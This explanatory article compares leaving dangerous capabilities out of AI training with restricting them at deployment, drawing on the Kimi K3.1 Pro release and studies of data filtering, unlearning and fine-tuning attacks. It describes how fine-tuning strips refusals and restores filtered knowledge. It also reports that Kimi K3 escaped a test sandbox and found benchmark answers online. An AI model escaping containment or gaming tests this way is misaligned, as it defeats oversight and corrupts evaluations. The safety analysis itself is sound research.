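# Never training an AI capability versus withholding it at deployment

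## How AI systems gain a capability and how access to it is controlled

The skills that make an artificial intelligence (AI) model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. A developer that fears such misuse can hold a capability back in two ways. The first, called omission or never training, is to leave the relevant material and tasks out of training so that none of the developer's models ever has the capability. The second, called withholding, is to include them in training and then restrict who may use the capability, or for what. In both cases, a capability is something a model can do when someone tries seriously to make it do it, even if it normally refuses.

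Developers use both approaches. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had cut the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it was about to publish for anyone to download, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out, from their tests, that new models would help someone create a biological weapon. They instead tightened security and added controls on use and live monitoring, according to *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025).

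### From training text to skill

A language model acquires its abilities through training rather than being programmed with them by hand. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training the model makes guesses, and an algorithm measures the errors and adjusts the weights so that the next guesses are slightly better. Everything the finished model can do depends on these weights, and an ordinary model does not store chemistry and hacking in separate blocks of them. A developer therefore cannot simply delete a subject afterwards, which is the main reason developers omit a capability by changing the training material rather than the finished model.

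Companies seldom disclose how they train their best models. One large exception is K2 Horizon, a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The institute released the weights, code, training data and methods together in September 2026 (MBZUAI, 2026). Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes the largest model's development from start to finish. That model has about 379 billion weights, stored in a 758-gigabyte file.

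Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The K2 flagship was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. A developer that wants to leave a subject out can remove the documents that teach it before training begins, which is called data filtering. For biology, this might mean removing papers on how to make a virus spread more easily; for hacking, it might mean removing worked examples of breaking into software. No team can read trillions of tokens, so software has to do the sorting, and Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 update that developers can hardly be sure of catching every harmful document in a collection of that size. K2 Horizon's developers also generated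 roughly 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text by machine, and filtering web pages does little good if the generated text contains the same material.

Mid-training comes next, though the term has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final tuning, typically on more specialised data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening chosen skills, such as mathematics and coding, without losing general ones. The K2 flagship model was mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, reasoning, code, instruction following, and records of AI agents using tools to work on tasks. Over four steps, the amount of text it could take in at once grew from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens.

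Omitting a skill is in one respect easier in mid-training. The developer chooses mid-training data to build particular skills, so it can leave one out largely by not commissioning data for it. For example, a developer could drop records in which an agent looks for security holes and keep the other coding records. Sorting the records still takes judgement, because programmers also look for flaws in order to fix them.

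Post-training is the final stage of training, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks instead of imitating text. The model works in an environment such as a sealed-off computer or a search engine. A program scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The K2 team used this method to train five expert versions of the flagship, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to abstain). It then merged their weights into one model, which took a few minutes. Finally, the team used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations, to address gaps found in testing.

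At this stage, a developer can leave out a whole kind of practice. If it trains its experts separately, as the K2 team did, it can omit a domain by building no environment for it. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

Most of the time and money goes into the early stages of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the schedule for another fully open model, with 32 billion weights. On a cluster of 1,024 graphics chips, pretraining and mid-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The total cost was about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. A developer that filters pretraining text therefore has to decide what to remove before it has a finished model to test, whereas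 it can add or drop a reinforcement-learning environment in the last weeks. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in that year's full edition of the safety report, found that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training. If a developer filters only the pretraining text, the model could still gain the capability in post-training.

### Release and the gates in front of a capable model

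Refusal training is a part of post-training that teaches a model to turn down certain requests without adding any skill. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. Another is adversarial training, in which developers devise attacks that draw out harmful answers and then train the model to resist them. Refusal training counts as withholding even though it happens during training, because the knowledge stays in the weights and only how readily the model uses it changes.

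Refusal is one example of a gate, meaning any control between a capable model and its users. The other gates a developer can set up depend on how it releases the model. With a hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the weights stay on machines the company controls, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. Since every request and reply passes through those machines, the company can add a classifier, a separate program that inspects the traffic and blocks what looks dangerous. It can also require proof of identity, close accounts, admit only a few trusted organisations or, as the strictest gate, not release the model at all.

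K2 Horizon has open weights instead. Anyone can download the 758-gigabyte file, run it and alter it, and the institute cannot recall it. The model runs without a classifier unless the downloader installs one. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), open-weight models largely lack the layer of deployment-time safeguards. The remaining limits come from the weights themselves, through the model's refusals and the gaps in what it learned.

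Refusals in open-weight models do not hold up well against fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a relatively small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Other people fine-tune open models to remove their safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues describe many such versions already in circulation. Fine-tuning can also teach a model what its developer left out, so the protection an omission gives depends on how much time, data and money someone needs to reverse it.

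Distillation transfers capability from one model to another by training a "student" model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 report, cite researchers who tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. The method needs only the outputs, so it works on hosted models too. Access controls on a hosted model therefore have to stop users from misusing individual answers and competitors from training on thousands of harmless-looking ones. Distillation can also reintroduce a capability that a developer left out by filtering its training data, if the developer then trains on the outputs of a model whose makers did not filter theirs.

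Most of the skills that worry developers are dual-use, meaning they serve both protective and harmful ends, so either restraint can sacrifice legitimate uses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that writes working code, which also helps create malware. A developer that aggressively filters training data to prevent hacking risks weakening the system's coding ability, which is among the things customers pay for most readily. Controlling access at deployment creates a similar problem for individual requests, because a company testing its own network and an attacker testing someone else's may send much the same request.

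### What you don't have can't leak

Chemical engineers argued over a similar choice in the 1970s. In 1974 an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Three years later Trevor Kletz, of the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer, explains Kletz's argument in CEP (2012), a magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Kletz argued that designers should ask whether a plant needs its large stocks of flammable or toxic material before they consider the equipment that guards them. Alarms and relief valves can fail, and a plant doesn't need them for a hazard it doesn't have. Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design.

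The disaster at Bhopal, India, in December 1984 supported both halves of the argument. A Union Carbide pesticide plant there stored a large quantity of methyl isocyanate, a toxic and very volatile liquid. Water got into a tank, and the temperature and pressure inside rose. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes the state of the plant's safeguards. The operators had moved the tank's refrigeration to another part of the plant. The scrubber meant to neutralise the gas was not running, and the flare tower meant to burn it was out of service because of corroded pipes. The last safeguard, a water curtain, was too small for a release of that size. More than 40 tons escaped, and reportedly close to 3,800 residents died immediately.

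Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate at the Bhopal plant, not a raw material or a product. Kletz called storing it "convenient but nonessential" in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009). If the plant had used the chemical as soon as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe.

Never training a capability is like never storing a hazardous chemical at a plant, and access controls at deployment are like the scrubber and flare that treat or burn a leak. Hendershot divides safeguards into four types. Inherent safeguards remove or greatly reduce the hazard, passive ones limit it without any device having to act, active ones must work when needed, and procedural ones depend on people following rules. A classifier is active, and an identity check is mostly procedural. Refusal is harder to classify. It is perhaps closest to a passive safeguard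 such as a reactor vessel with walls thick enough to contain a runaway reaction, because no separate device has to switch on. But the capability is still in the model, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusal behavior.

Kletz asked designers to make a low inventory of hazardous material one of their aims. He did not want to ban plants with large stocks, because alternatives would take time and might often prove impossible. Hendershot's example of an impossible case is gasoline, whose flammability makes it both dangerous and useful. Much of hacking seems similar, since it draws on the same understanding of code that makes a good programmer. Detailed knowledge of how to enhance a pathogen may be closer to the Bhopal intermediate, since few customers would miss it.

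A skill missing from a model can partly return as the model gets better at everything else. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a version without the filtering, but InternetUA reports that it still outperformed the company's previous model. The filter may have missed some material, or general coding ability may have carried over, and quite possibly both happened, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

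The comparison with chemical plants is also weaker when other firms offer the same capability. When a chemical company empties a hazardous tank, its neighbours are safer whatever a competitor stores in another city. An AI developer that omits a capability protects the public only from its own model. If a rival publishes open weights with the same capability, would-be attackers still have access to it, as does anyone who wants to distil it into another model.

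These differences leave a developer with three practical questions that a plant manager could mostly ignore. The first is how much business a company would lose by omitting or withholding a dual-use skill when a rival does neither. Omitting the skill may weaken the product, and withholding it means the company has paid for something it can sell only in part. The second is how to verify either restraint. An inspector can see that a tank is empty, but an outsider would need another way to establish that a model file of several hundred billion numbers lacks a skill, or that a company's access controls work and stay in place. The third is whom either restraint still protects if a rival releases the capability, and what the developer that held back can do next.

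## What separates a missing capability from a withheld one

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute compared American models with Kimi K3, Moonshot's predecessor to K3.1 Pro, on writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to break into it. The public can hardly get such help from the American models because safeguards around them block the requests. When the institute switched those safeguards off, the American models did far better than K3.

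A capability is missing if no set of weights the developer holds has it. If at least one set does, the developer is withholding the capability from everyone who can't use those weights. Someone who wanted an advanced exploit probably wouldn't have gotten one from either the American companies' models or K3, but the American companies were withholding the skill, while K3 mostly didn't have it.

A capability can also be missing by accident. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain part of K3's gap. If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, those answers would have included few advanced exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for them. A capability that Anthropic withheld would then be partly missing from K3. This is a guess about how Moonshot trained K3, but the mechanism is plausible.

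### How long each restraint takes to undo

The yes-or-no question groups a company that could build the capability in a week with one that has never trained a model. Measuring the time and money each would need to make the capability available separates them. Olmo 3's post-training cost about $440,000, and the stages before it cost about $2.3 million. Models with trillions of weights cost far more.

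The table below lists the restraints in order, from slowest to fastest to undo. The times are rough estimates for a developer that already has the staff and chips, and each "no" assumes that the omission worked.

| Practice | Does the developer hold capable weights? | What making the capability available takes | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run | No | Training a model from the start | Months |
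| Filtered pretraining | No | Further training on the missing documents, or a fresh start if that falls short | Weeks to months |
| Omitted reinforcement-learning tasks | No | Building the environments and training on them | Days to weeks |
| Unlearning after training | Yes, if an earlier copy survives, and possibly even if none does | Loading the earlier copy, or retraining | Minutes to weeks |
| Internal use only | Yes | A decision to release, and machines to serve customers | Days |
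| Refusal training | Yes | Loading the copy from before refusal training, or a short fine-tune | Hours |
| Vetted access | Yes | Approving more customers | Hours |
| Classifiers | Yes | Switching them off or loosening them | Minutes |

Keeping a model for internal use restricts the public more than any other gate, but it is low in the table because management can decide to reverse it without any further training. A strict limit on the public may barely limit the developer, and only never training the capability does much to limit the developer.

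If a developer keeps the documents its filter rejects, it has a sorted collection of the material it was worried about. It could later use that collection to teach the model the missing capability without searching the web again, so filtering constrains the developer less than it might seem to.

How long a restraint takes to undo also depends on who is undoing it. Someone who downloads open weights can easily get past every gate, but may lack the computing cluster needed to make up for filtered pretraining, and may have no reinforcement-learning environments. Omission appeals most to developers that publish their weights because it is the only kind of restraint in the table that is hard for a downloader to reverse.

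### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. The developer might penalise correct answers about enhancing pathogens while rewarding normal performance on everything else. Unlearning is attractive because the developer can see what the model learned before choosing what to remove, and it avoids the expense of repeating pretraining. It is also the hardest practice to classify as removing a capability or withholding it, for two reasons.

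Unlearning can leave earlier copies of a model that still have the capability. A model must learn something before a developer can remove it, so the developer once had weights with that capability. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, throughout training so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. Until the developer deletes every checkpoint that has the knowledge, it is withholding the capability, however thorough the unlearning was.

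Weights that have been trained to remove knowledge may still contain it. Training that penalises correct answers can succeed by teaching the model not to give them, much as refusal training does. An evaluator can check for this by fine-tuning the model on half of the removed facts and asking about the other half. A model that never learned the subject could answer only if it could work out the other half from the first. If the model does better on the other half than a comparison model that never saw the material, the facts were still in its weights before the fine-tuning.

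The training data needed to restore a skill is generally a fair guide to whether the skill was missing or withheld. If fine-tuning on harmless examples of following instructions is enough to make a model write exploits, the model already knew how, and the developer had suppressed the skill. If the fine-tuning data has to include many exploits, the skill was at least partly missing. Unlearning can remove a skill or only suppress it, depending on how well it works, so a developer should not get credit for omission just for using it.

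### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's October 2026 release is a harder case than any in the table because it involves two builds of the same model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with further post-training, which used much more computing power and included reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. K3's weights were already public, as The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

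*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter piece written with some help from AI about Moonshot's announcement, gives the fullest account of what Moonshot removed from training. As Moonshot scaled up post-training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security content scattered through its general mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement-learning mix. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

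According to Maier, Moonshot made both cuts after pretraining. K3.1 Pro starts from K3, so it should still contain whatever K3 learned about security from its pretraining text. The material and practice Moonshot left out were more specialised and belonged to later training, so this omission is among the quicker ones for a well-equipped developer to reverse.

*Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes xdev-bench-hard, the in-house test Moonshot used to measure the effect. The test uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must write an exploit that runs code of its choosing in an isolated environment and retrieves a secret string. It has up to three attempts, with no tight limit on time or generated text. These conditions are generous, and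 Antipov warns against reading a score of 81% as the ability to break into eight programs out of ten.

Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. The released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81%, and the build without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. Moonshot also tested DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, which scored 85.7%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

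All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. That is the smallest number that works, though 42 and various larger numbers also fit. If the test had 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro's drop with the filter was two tasks. Two training runs with identical data could easily differ by that much. Antipov attributes the gap to deliberate intervention rather than chance. The cuts were certainly deliberate, but a difference this small is weak evidence that they caused the drop.

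Outside tests show that the released model is good at hacking. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro scored 95% on the firm's version of CyberGym-E2E, a security test, up from 58% for K3, and 64% on the firm's Cyber Index, up from 41%.

Whether K3.1 Pro lacks the capability depends on how much skill counts as having it, which a developer should decide before training anything. If the capability is writing working exploits for widely used software, K3.1 Pro plainly has it and Moonshot omitted nothing. Only the skill that accounts for the difference between 81% and 90.5% could be missing.

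Moonshot does not seem to have tried to keep cyber capability out of its model. It argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that seldom get a security review. AsiaOne quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard depends on what other models can do, and Moonshot defends the release by comparing it with closed ones. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro trails proprietary models that had been public for at least three months.

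How K3.1 Pro compares with other open models in hacking depends on the test. On xdev-bench-hard, the cuts took Moonshot's model from slightly above DeepSeek's to slightly below it. On the Cyber Index, Franzen reports that the released K3.1 Pro scores 64%, compared with 57% for a build of the DeepSeek model. This is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim, which concerns the frontier set by all models, but it means that K3.1 Pro did not consistently stay behind its open rivals.

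### The build that scored 90.5%

Telling which restraint Moonshot itself was practising requires knowing what happened to the other build. AsiaOne calls it "a similar version without the risk-reduction measures", and Maier calls it a checkpoint. *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a user-uploaded column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, calls it an internal version. None of the three mentions whether Moonshot kept it.

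Moonshot could easily have kept the build. Antipov gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, as in K2 Horizon's published file, they would take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Developers rarely throw away the product of an expensive training run, so Moonshot probably still has the build, though this is only a guess.

If Moonshot did keep it, the company withheld the last part of the model's hacking ability, even though that ability is missing from the version the public can download. Anyone else who wanted that ability would have to train it back in, while Moonshot would only have to load a file. The same release would then belong in two different rows of the table, one for the public and one for Moonshot.

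If Moonshot deleted the build, it has also omitted the capability rather than withheld it, but the omission is not very deep because the company still has K3's weights, a recipe it knows will work, and probably the security data and tasks it took out. It could repeat the post-training, which was a large job for this model, or give the released version extra training on what it had missed. The second option would probably take much less work.

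In either case Moonshot held the stronger model for at least as long as the test took. The cleanest way to find out what a filter achieves is to train one model with it and another without it, but the second is the model the developer had decided not to make. A company can delete the unfiltered model afterwards, or it can compare a much smaller pair, as researchers often do in filtering experiments, and accept that the results may not carry over to a large model with stronger general skills. Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same comparison as Moonshot. That would be useful, but each developer that did so at full size would have to build the capable version first.

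TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that the weights were on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. Antipov had noted earlier that no one yet knew how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot had tried to weaken, and for people outside Moonshot that question is still open. Fine-tuning a model this size takes a lot of hardware, which rules out most hobbyists but not a well-funded criminal group or a government. A group that can afford the hardware starts with a model that already solves 81% of the tasks.

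### When a search tool supplies the knowledge

Suppose a model has read nothing about a certain kind of software flaw but is good at reading technical documents. It fails to write an exploit for the flaw on its own, but succeeds when a search tool lets it find and follow a description of the flaw. The model and the tool together have the capability, even though the weights lack the knowledge.

Anyone seriously trying to get the exploit would connect the model to a search tool, so the model counts as having the capability, and the developer omitted only facts from its training. Omitting facts helps only to the extent that nobody can supply them while the model is working. It should work better for unpublished details, or for practical know-how that documents convey badly, than for anything a competent search can find.

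This may partly explain why Moonshot's cuts had such a small effect. xdev-bench-hard gives the model the source code and a hint, so much of what it measures is skill at using the information provided. Removing security documents from training does little to weaken that skill, because ordinary programming also builds it. Models can also look for information without being asked. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a test sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and found a benchmark's answers online.

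With a hosted model, the developer can filter what the search tool returns or remove the tool. This combines both restraints, since the facts are missing from the weights and the model is blocked from retrieving them through search. With open weights, the user chooses the tools, so the developer can rely only on having left the facts out of training.

### A capability nobody has tried to bring out

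Models can also have skills their developers have not noticed. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's exploit tasks. Its successor solved four-fifths after more post-training, from which Moonshot had removed security data and tasks. According to Antipov, Moonshot attributes the gain to spillover, meaning that better programming, debugging and persistence on long tasks improve hacking by themselves. The extra training may have taught the model something new, or K3 may already have had much of the skill and lacked only the persistence to use it. The scores fit both explanations, but the two have different implications for K3, whose weights anyone can download.

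To tell the two apart, testers need elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. They could give K3 better instructions, more attempts, a debugger and other tools, then lightly fine-tune it on general coding, and see how far its score rises before anyone trains it on exploits. If the score rises most of the way, K3 had the capability in July and the early tests missed it.

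Narrow testing makes such misses more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, estimated K3's overall hacking capability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve exploit development. It tested other models on more tasks from more areas of security, so it gives K3's estimate a wider margin of error. Even if K3 did poorly on ExploitBench, it might still be good at other parts of hacking, such as moving through a company's network after a break-in.

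A capability that hasn't appeared in testing should be recorded as "unknown" rather than "missing" until someone has made a serious attempt to elicit it. If the model turns out to have it, the developer has neither left it out nor deliberately withheld it, because it had no reason to restrict access to a capability it didn't know about. General safeguards might catch some misuse, but only by luck. This is arguably worse than deliberate withholding, and a developer that filters its training data and then tests lightly can end up in this position while believing it has omitted the capability.

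### Omission covers everything a company holds

Product names don't reliably show whether a capability is missing or withheld. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are the same model with different deployment restrictions, while the name Kimi K3.1 Pro covers a released model and, at least for a time, a stronger internal one. A company can truthfully say that a product can't write advanced exploits while also storing a different set of weights that can.

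A developer has therefore omitted a capability only if none of the models it keeps has it. Those models include checkpoints from before unlearning, expert models trained separately and later merged, builds trained without a filter for comparison, larger models used only as teachers for distillation, and unnamed research models. If even one of them has the capability, the company is withholding it, because a thief could copy the weights, an employee could misuse them, or new management could decide to sell them.

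A developer can still usefully make the narrower claim that its published model lacks a capability and that it holds another model that has it. Downloaders then know what they are getting, and everyone else knows that the other model still has to be guarded. For a company that publishes weights, the first half of the claim may matter most, because the company can never take back the published copy.

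## How well leaving material out of training keeps a capability out

In the best public test of omission, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without the biology most relevant to weapons. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models differed in little except their training text, so filtering can explain most of the gap in capability between them.

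Such tests are rare. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, who helped write the paper, said they cost too much for most academic and nonprofit groups. Large companies could afford them but reveal little about their pretraining. OpenAI has acknowledged filtering "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" out of the pretraining data for an open-weight model. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers that mentioned such filtering had said precisely what they removed or how they checked that the removal worked.

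### Filtering 400 million documents

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plainer account of the same project, reports that the team had over 400 million documents to sort. Running a good classifier on all of them would take a lot of compute. A keyword search takes little compute but removes too much, because a word like "pathogen" also appears in advice on washing lettuce. The team therefore runs the keyword search first, then uses the classifier on the documents it flags.

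1. The team started with 24,453 scientific papers that an earlier project had collected as examples of biology with some bearing on weapons. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, drew up a list of telltale terms from them.
2. Software checked every training document against the list. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in, which settled the matter for about 92% of the pretraining text.
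3. A classifier read the rest. For this the team used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, and fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell weapons-relevant biology from general biology and everyday text.
4. The classifier scored each document, and the team dropped those above a set threshold.

The whole job took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that went into training a model.

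The team trained its two main filtered models with a "strong" filter and a "weak" one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword list caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those for mid-training. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it kept documents that the classifier judged harmless and removed about 5%. Both models therefore missed a good deal of harmless biology, and much of the protection described below came from keyword matching.

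Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, those given filtered data were trained on some documents more than once.

### What the filtered models knew

The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of roughly 1,200 harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects that someone would need to understand before making a biological weapon. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. It also built a harder version in which the model never sees the choices together, and the score depends on which answer it gives the highest probability.

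The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, as intended, but above models treated with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is a kind of unlearning that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful examples.

The team found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, or on exam questions in 53 subjects. Those subjects excluded virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology, so the finding concerns abilities unrelated to biology. A company selling to biologists would want to check for losses in biology too.

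Anthropic got a much weaker result from a similar experiment at about the same time. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance was again 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The test could hardly have shown a large effect, because even the unfiltered model scored little better than chance.

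In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, the best classifier was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when they added it as a second check on the documents their main filter had flagged, the resulting model scored slightly higher on harmful questions than a model with no filtering at all. They suspect that the machine-written documents in the preliminary tests were too unlike real pretraining text. A filter's accuracy on sample documents is therefore weak evidence of what the model will learn.

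Anthropic later decided against relying on data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific material had small effects, and a filter broad enough to work would probably have removed much ordinary chemistry and biology. Without published numbers, it is hard to tell how far Anthropic pushed the method. But its models are far more capable than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so its experience is a reason for caution about the academic results.

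### Attempts to put the knowledge back

A downloadable model needs to know little at release and also resist learning the material later, because users can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues tested this resistance by fine-tuning their models on the 24,453 weapons-relevant papers for about 10,000 steps (each a small update to the weights) and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this attack better than the models with circuit breaking did, by more than a factor of ten.

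A second attack, which used only Wikipedia text with no specialized biology, quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking had therefore only suppressed the knowledge, which was largely missing from the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not a lot. The attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little money. The researchers expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The benchmark and its collection of papers cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material would need rarer expertise. That obstacle is plausible for a lone amateur, but a state weapons programme already employs people who could write such a collection, though it also needs the model less.

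A simpler attack, giving the model the missing facts along with the question, works much better. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet use the abstracts of weapons-relevant papers to write 1,000 questions that would be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, because they could use facts they had never learned in training.

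Circuit breaking did better here, since it damaged the models' ability to use such material even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. An attacker who fine-tuned a model and also supplied the abstract defeated every combination the team tried.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right abstract could read it themselves, so the model adds little. I would accept that for a single fact in a single abstract if models stayed at this level. But a model that can search hundreds of papers and reconcile their methods does work that the user could not easily do alone, and current models are much closer to that than the models the paper tested. Kyle O'Brien, the paper's joint first author, has since become more pessimistic. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he worries that companies treat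 filtering as a robust solution, and he expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

### Whether bigger models stay ignorant

These models have 6.9 billion weights, which makes them much smaller than commercial ones, and filtering could work better or worse on larger models. A larger model would have learned more from the removed text, so it loses more without it. But it also learns more from each page the filter misses, and can work out more for itself. Three later studies trained models of different sizes to see which effect is stronger.

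In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep it out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while preserving biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about a hydroponic farm mentions salmonella in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or drop the entire article, but a token filter can remove the few medical words and leave the rest.

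To label individual tokens as medical, Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks down the internal activity of an existing model, Google's Gemma 2, into thousands of separate features, and picked out 600 that respond to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it activated several of these features, and also labelled neighbouring tokens that responded more weakly. They then used the labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute, and ran it on the full training text. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the new model to predict it.

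This left the largest model able to predict medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered 1.8-billion-weight models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one answered a question by saying that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The factor of 7,000 applies before any fine-tuning, which restored the medical knowledge far sooner than that number might suggest. Rathi and Radford counted the tokens of medical text needed to match an unfiltered model. At the largest size, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Larger filtered models had a bigger gap in medical knowledge at release, but took less fine-tuning to restore relative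 to their original training.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports a different result for models that work with proteins instead of words. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. Biologists use such models to predict the effects of mutations, which is useful for vaccines and possibly for making a virus more dangerous. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, and in some versions they also removed similar proteins from other organisms.

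Filtering hurt the larger models more here too. One test compares predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. On viral proteins, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.124 for the 3-billion-weight model and by 0.068 for the 650-million-weight model, while the drops for smaller models were too small to be sure of. Performance on other proteins barely changed. Most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered models had performed best, so the average is a poor guide to how much filtering reduces performance on other viruses, such as influenza.

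Undoing the filter was cheap. Restoring the largest model's general performance on viral sequences took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore and needed a larger share of the training tokens, which contradicts what Rathi and Radford found in language models. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that a single run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack costs about $50. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data, which is a safe assumption for these models because viral protein sequences are mostly public.

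*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) filters out the documents with the most medical content, then also uses some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step that adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the removed text. This resembles unlearning, but it runs from the start of training, so there is no earlier checkpoint with medical knowledge.

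At about one billion weights, the DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's medical predictions, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The ratio between the two grew from 3 at the smallest model size to 20 at the largest. General knowledge declined only slightly, though biology declined more. Filtering alone did not become more effective as the models grew. The smallest filtered model needed 0.13 million tokens and the largest needed slightly fewer, and filtering reduced performance on medical questions by about the same amount at each size.

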